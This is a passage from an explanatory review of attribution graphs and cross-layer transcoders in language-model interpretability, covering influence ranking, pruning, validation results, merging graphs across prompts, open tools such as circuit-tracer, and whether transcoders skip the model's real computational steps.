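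Finally, a single prompt has a particular output to explain, so researchers can rank nodes by their influence on it. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

For example, if an output gets 75% of its input from one feature, and that feature gets 40% of its input from an earlier one, the earlier feature's influence on the output through that path is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. The global graph can't be used to rank features by influence in this way because it is not tied to any one output.

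### Pruning and validation

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges.

They measure the cost with a completeness score, which estimates how much of the input to the important nodes the graph explains. Anything they prune counts as unexplained. These are the results for one prompt, which asks 18L to complete the acronym of the invented International Advanced Security Group:

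| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, a reader has only 55 nodes to interpret, but 30% of the input to the important nodes is unexplained. Other prompts give larger graphs, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning.

To test whether influence in the graph predicts effects in the original model, the team removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the later features changed. The graphs' rankings of these effects had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the graphs identify many of the important interactions. However, both rankings ignore sign, so the correlation doesn't show whether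 the graphs predict which features rise or fall. The procedure also makes the expected effect on directly connected features almost certain, as it did in the addition experiments.

A stricter test disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each further layer, so the graphs are more trustworthy over a few layers than over many.

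A graph may fail after an intervention partly because it lists only the features that were active before. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examines this in autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest activations, so that when one feature drops out, another from just below the cut-off replaces it. The graphs predicted the results of interventions far better when the active features were selected again after each predicted change.

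### What one graph leaves out

Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it can't explain why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but omits the interesting step, in which a head presumably attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt" before.

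In that case, one can guess the mechanism from earlier research. This is harder for the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the graph did not show how Haiku identified 1945, option B, as correct. The researchers suspect that the three "correct answer" features direct attention to the right option, but they consider other explanations possible, such as the model marking "B" and "1945" as belonging together and using that mark to attend directly to the letter.

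The researchers say this problem made the graphs essentially useless for many prompts. They chose case studies in which attention was not crucial, so their published successes do not show how often the method works on an arbitrary prompt.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* tries to fill this gap. For a chosen pair of positions, it calculates how the other features in the graph affect both sides of the match that determines attention. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", the resulting graph separated into features for "opposite", "large" and bracketed tokens, and the output "small". But the researchers had trained the model further to make its attention sparse, so the method is not yet a way to read the attention of an unmodified model.

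Error nodes cause a different kind of gap. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software even though the user had scrambled the spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The request was unlike ordinary text, which probably made it harder for the CLT to reconstruct.

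Even a complete and accurate graph would cover only one prompt. In their review with researchers from other organisations, Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers, so the addition study also needed the fixed weights. Researchers can't tell from the graph alone whether a path belongs to a rule the model uses everywhere or to an exception that applies to this prompt.

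### Combining graphs from many prompts

The 2025 review listed merging attribution graphs as an open question, and several groups have since tried it. The simplest approach is to count how often features recur across graphs, much as Anthropic did when it ranked features by their average influence over 200 harmful prompts.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which features feed linear probes for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, instead of which features feed the next-token prediction. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's internal state. The researchers pooled the graphs of 100 prompts for each concept. The graphs differed in their less important parts but shared a core of features. The features that best predicted the probe's result appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature.

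Most features are rarely active, so a random feature is a weak baseline. If a random feature appeared in 2% of the graphs, the core features would appear in 12% to 42%, and each core feature would still be missing from most graphs. Comparing the core features with others that are active equally often would show more clearly whether they are specific to the concept. Even when graphs share features, the connections between those features may differ.

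*Circuit-Diff* (2026), which looks for the features behind a particular fact, keeps the fact the same and varies the wording. The same feature can be active at different positions in different wordings, so the method first adds up its scores over all positions. It then rescales the scores within each prompt and discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different prompts. With Φ(p) for a feature's score on prompt p, and m prompts, the combined score is

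score = ( (1/m) Σ Φ(p)^ρ )^(1/ρ).

The choice of ρ determines which features rank as important. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four wordings, and another scores 4 on the first wording and 0 on the rest. Both average 1. With ρ = ½, the first feature still scores 1 and the second only 0.25, so the ranking favours features that recur across wordings. With ρ = 2, the second scores 2 and ranks higher. Setting ρ = ½ is more useful for finding a general mechanism, although it penalises a mechanism that the dictionary has split into several features, each active on only some of the wordings.

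Averaging assumes that the model does the same thing on every prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that it often does not, even within a single task. If 90 prompts use one mechanism and 10 use another, a component with an effect of 1 only in the second mechanism averages 0.1 and might fall below the cut-off. The combined circuit could also join parts of both mechanisms into one that the model does not use on any prompt. The paper therefore proposes grouping prompts by mechanism before averaging. The grouping depends on attribution scores that reflect the mechanism accurately, and on choices such as the number of groups.

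*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also sorts circuits into families before summarising them. It traces one circuit per prompt and gives each family a representative circuit. But its nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers. GPT-2 small has only 156 of these, and they are the same on every prompt, so they are easy to match. The researchers found that they needed finer detail than the list of nodes to sort the circuits well. Transcoder features would provide far more detail but overlap much less between prompts.

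Researchers can also compare the shapes of the graphs without merging them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural patterns that distinguish sound steps from faulty ones. Such a pattern can hold across many prompts and may help detect errors, but it is not a circuit that explains how the model reasons.

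These methods can produce a graph for a limited set of prompts, but not one that holds for all text. If researchers averaged the direct connections over increasingly varied prompts, they would get something close to ERA, with the same drawbacks.

### Open tools

Anyone can now draw an attribution graph for a small open model. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library that computes a graph from a single prompt, prunes it, displays it, and lets the user change features to test the result. The library supports models of up to 14 billion parameters. By default, it starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those account for 95% of the probability. The Neuronpedia website offers the same method for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, with no programming needed. According to the 2025 review, users had generated over 7,000 graphs there.

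In one example, Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas, as Anthropic had found in Haiku. The researchers set the Texas features to −4 times their normal values and the California features to 10 times theirs. The most likely answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. This is evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, although the researchers had to change the features by large amounts to produce the effect.

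Later studies use the tools in much the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) drew graphs for Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, keeping at most the 7,500 most influential features. Each graph took from a few seconds to a minute or two. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) kept 4,096 features per prompt, then pruned each graph to 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a model that also takes images, but human experts still had to work out the final circuit from each graph. *CLT-Forge* (2026), another open library, lets researchers train their own CLTs.

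Hanna and colleagues describe no function that calculates the global graph, but users could calculate it themselves because the encoder and decoder vectors are public. Calculating one feature's connections in the 2.5-million-feature CLT for Gemma-2-2B is easy, since it takes at most 2.5 million dot products. The whole dictionary has about 3 trillion virtual weights, which would fill 6 terabytes at two bytes each. The lack of a good way to filter these weights is a bigger obstacle than storing them. Hanna and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how to combine several prompts' circuits into one account of a task.

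### Can a CLT skip the model's real steps?

Global and local graphs both depend on the transcoder having learned the same steps as the model. Some researchers object that training encourages cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to skip steps. A CLT feature in an early layer can write to every later layer, so it can supply the result of a later calculation without any feature for the step in between.

The researchers showed this with a tiny network whose weights they set by hand. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

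e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. Likewise, either g or h is 1 if c and d differ, and otherwise both are 0. The second layer has one neuron, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is positive only if both pairs differ. The network therefore needs two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

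A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Four of its first-layer features detected matching pairs. Four others each detected one of the four combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote the final answer directly, so the CLT had in effect learned a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders, which cannot write past their own layer, did learn the second step.

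The training penalty may encourage such shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each feature according to the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, this length is twice that of a single decoder vector, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty of one. Using one early feature instead of a chain of features therefore reduces the CLT's penalty.

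This kind of shortcut would distort both types of graph. The global graph would have a strong virtual weight from the early feature to whatever reads the final answer, with no intermediate node. The attribution graph uses the same features and vectors, so analyzing a single prompt would not restore the missing step. Error nodes would not reveal the problem, because the CLT's reconstruction is perfect. Suppressing the early feature in both layers at once would change the answer as the graph predicts, even though the graph shows the wrong mechanism. Cutting the link between the two layers of the original network would expose the mistake, because the network would fail.

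It is less clear how often this happens in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the most likely output came from the first two layers. Both results fit the objection, but a CLT should also shift activity to early layers when it works as intended and merges repeated copies of a concept.

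The researchers also compared graphs for the text of the MIT software licence, at the point where Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 others, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The CLT graph had no equivalent features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation. The CLT graph might be right, since nobody knows the model's true mechanism, but the effect of suppressing the verb features is evidence against that.

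One reply to the objection was that a missing step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, so the researchers should test the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. The researchers answered that two mechanisms can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently, as two methods of multiplication do. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model worked through an answer or looked it up needs the real steps, even if both methods always give the same result. Another reply was that the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed one feature.

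The researchers' preferred fix is to penalise the decoder for each layer separately, which would remove the reduced penalty for writing to many layers. They had not tested it, but someone who had tried it on Qwen3 models reported little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

Per-layer transcoders are not clearly better than CLTs overall. In 18L, Ameisen and colleagues found that the two designs matched the direction of the model's response to disturbances about equally well. In the 2025 review's tests on GPT-2 small, CLTs generally explained more of the influence on the output at the same level of sparsity. Using larger transcoders may not help either. Lindsey and colleagues' work on mixtures of linear transforms compared how transcoders and the original MLP layers of 18L respond to very small input changes, and the match appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew.
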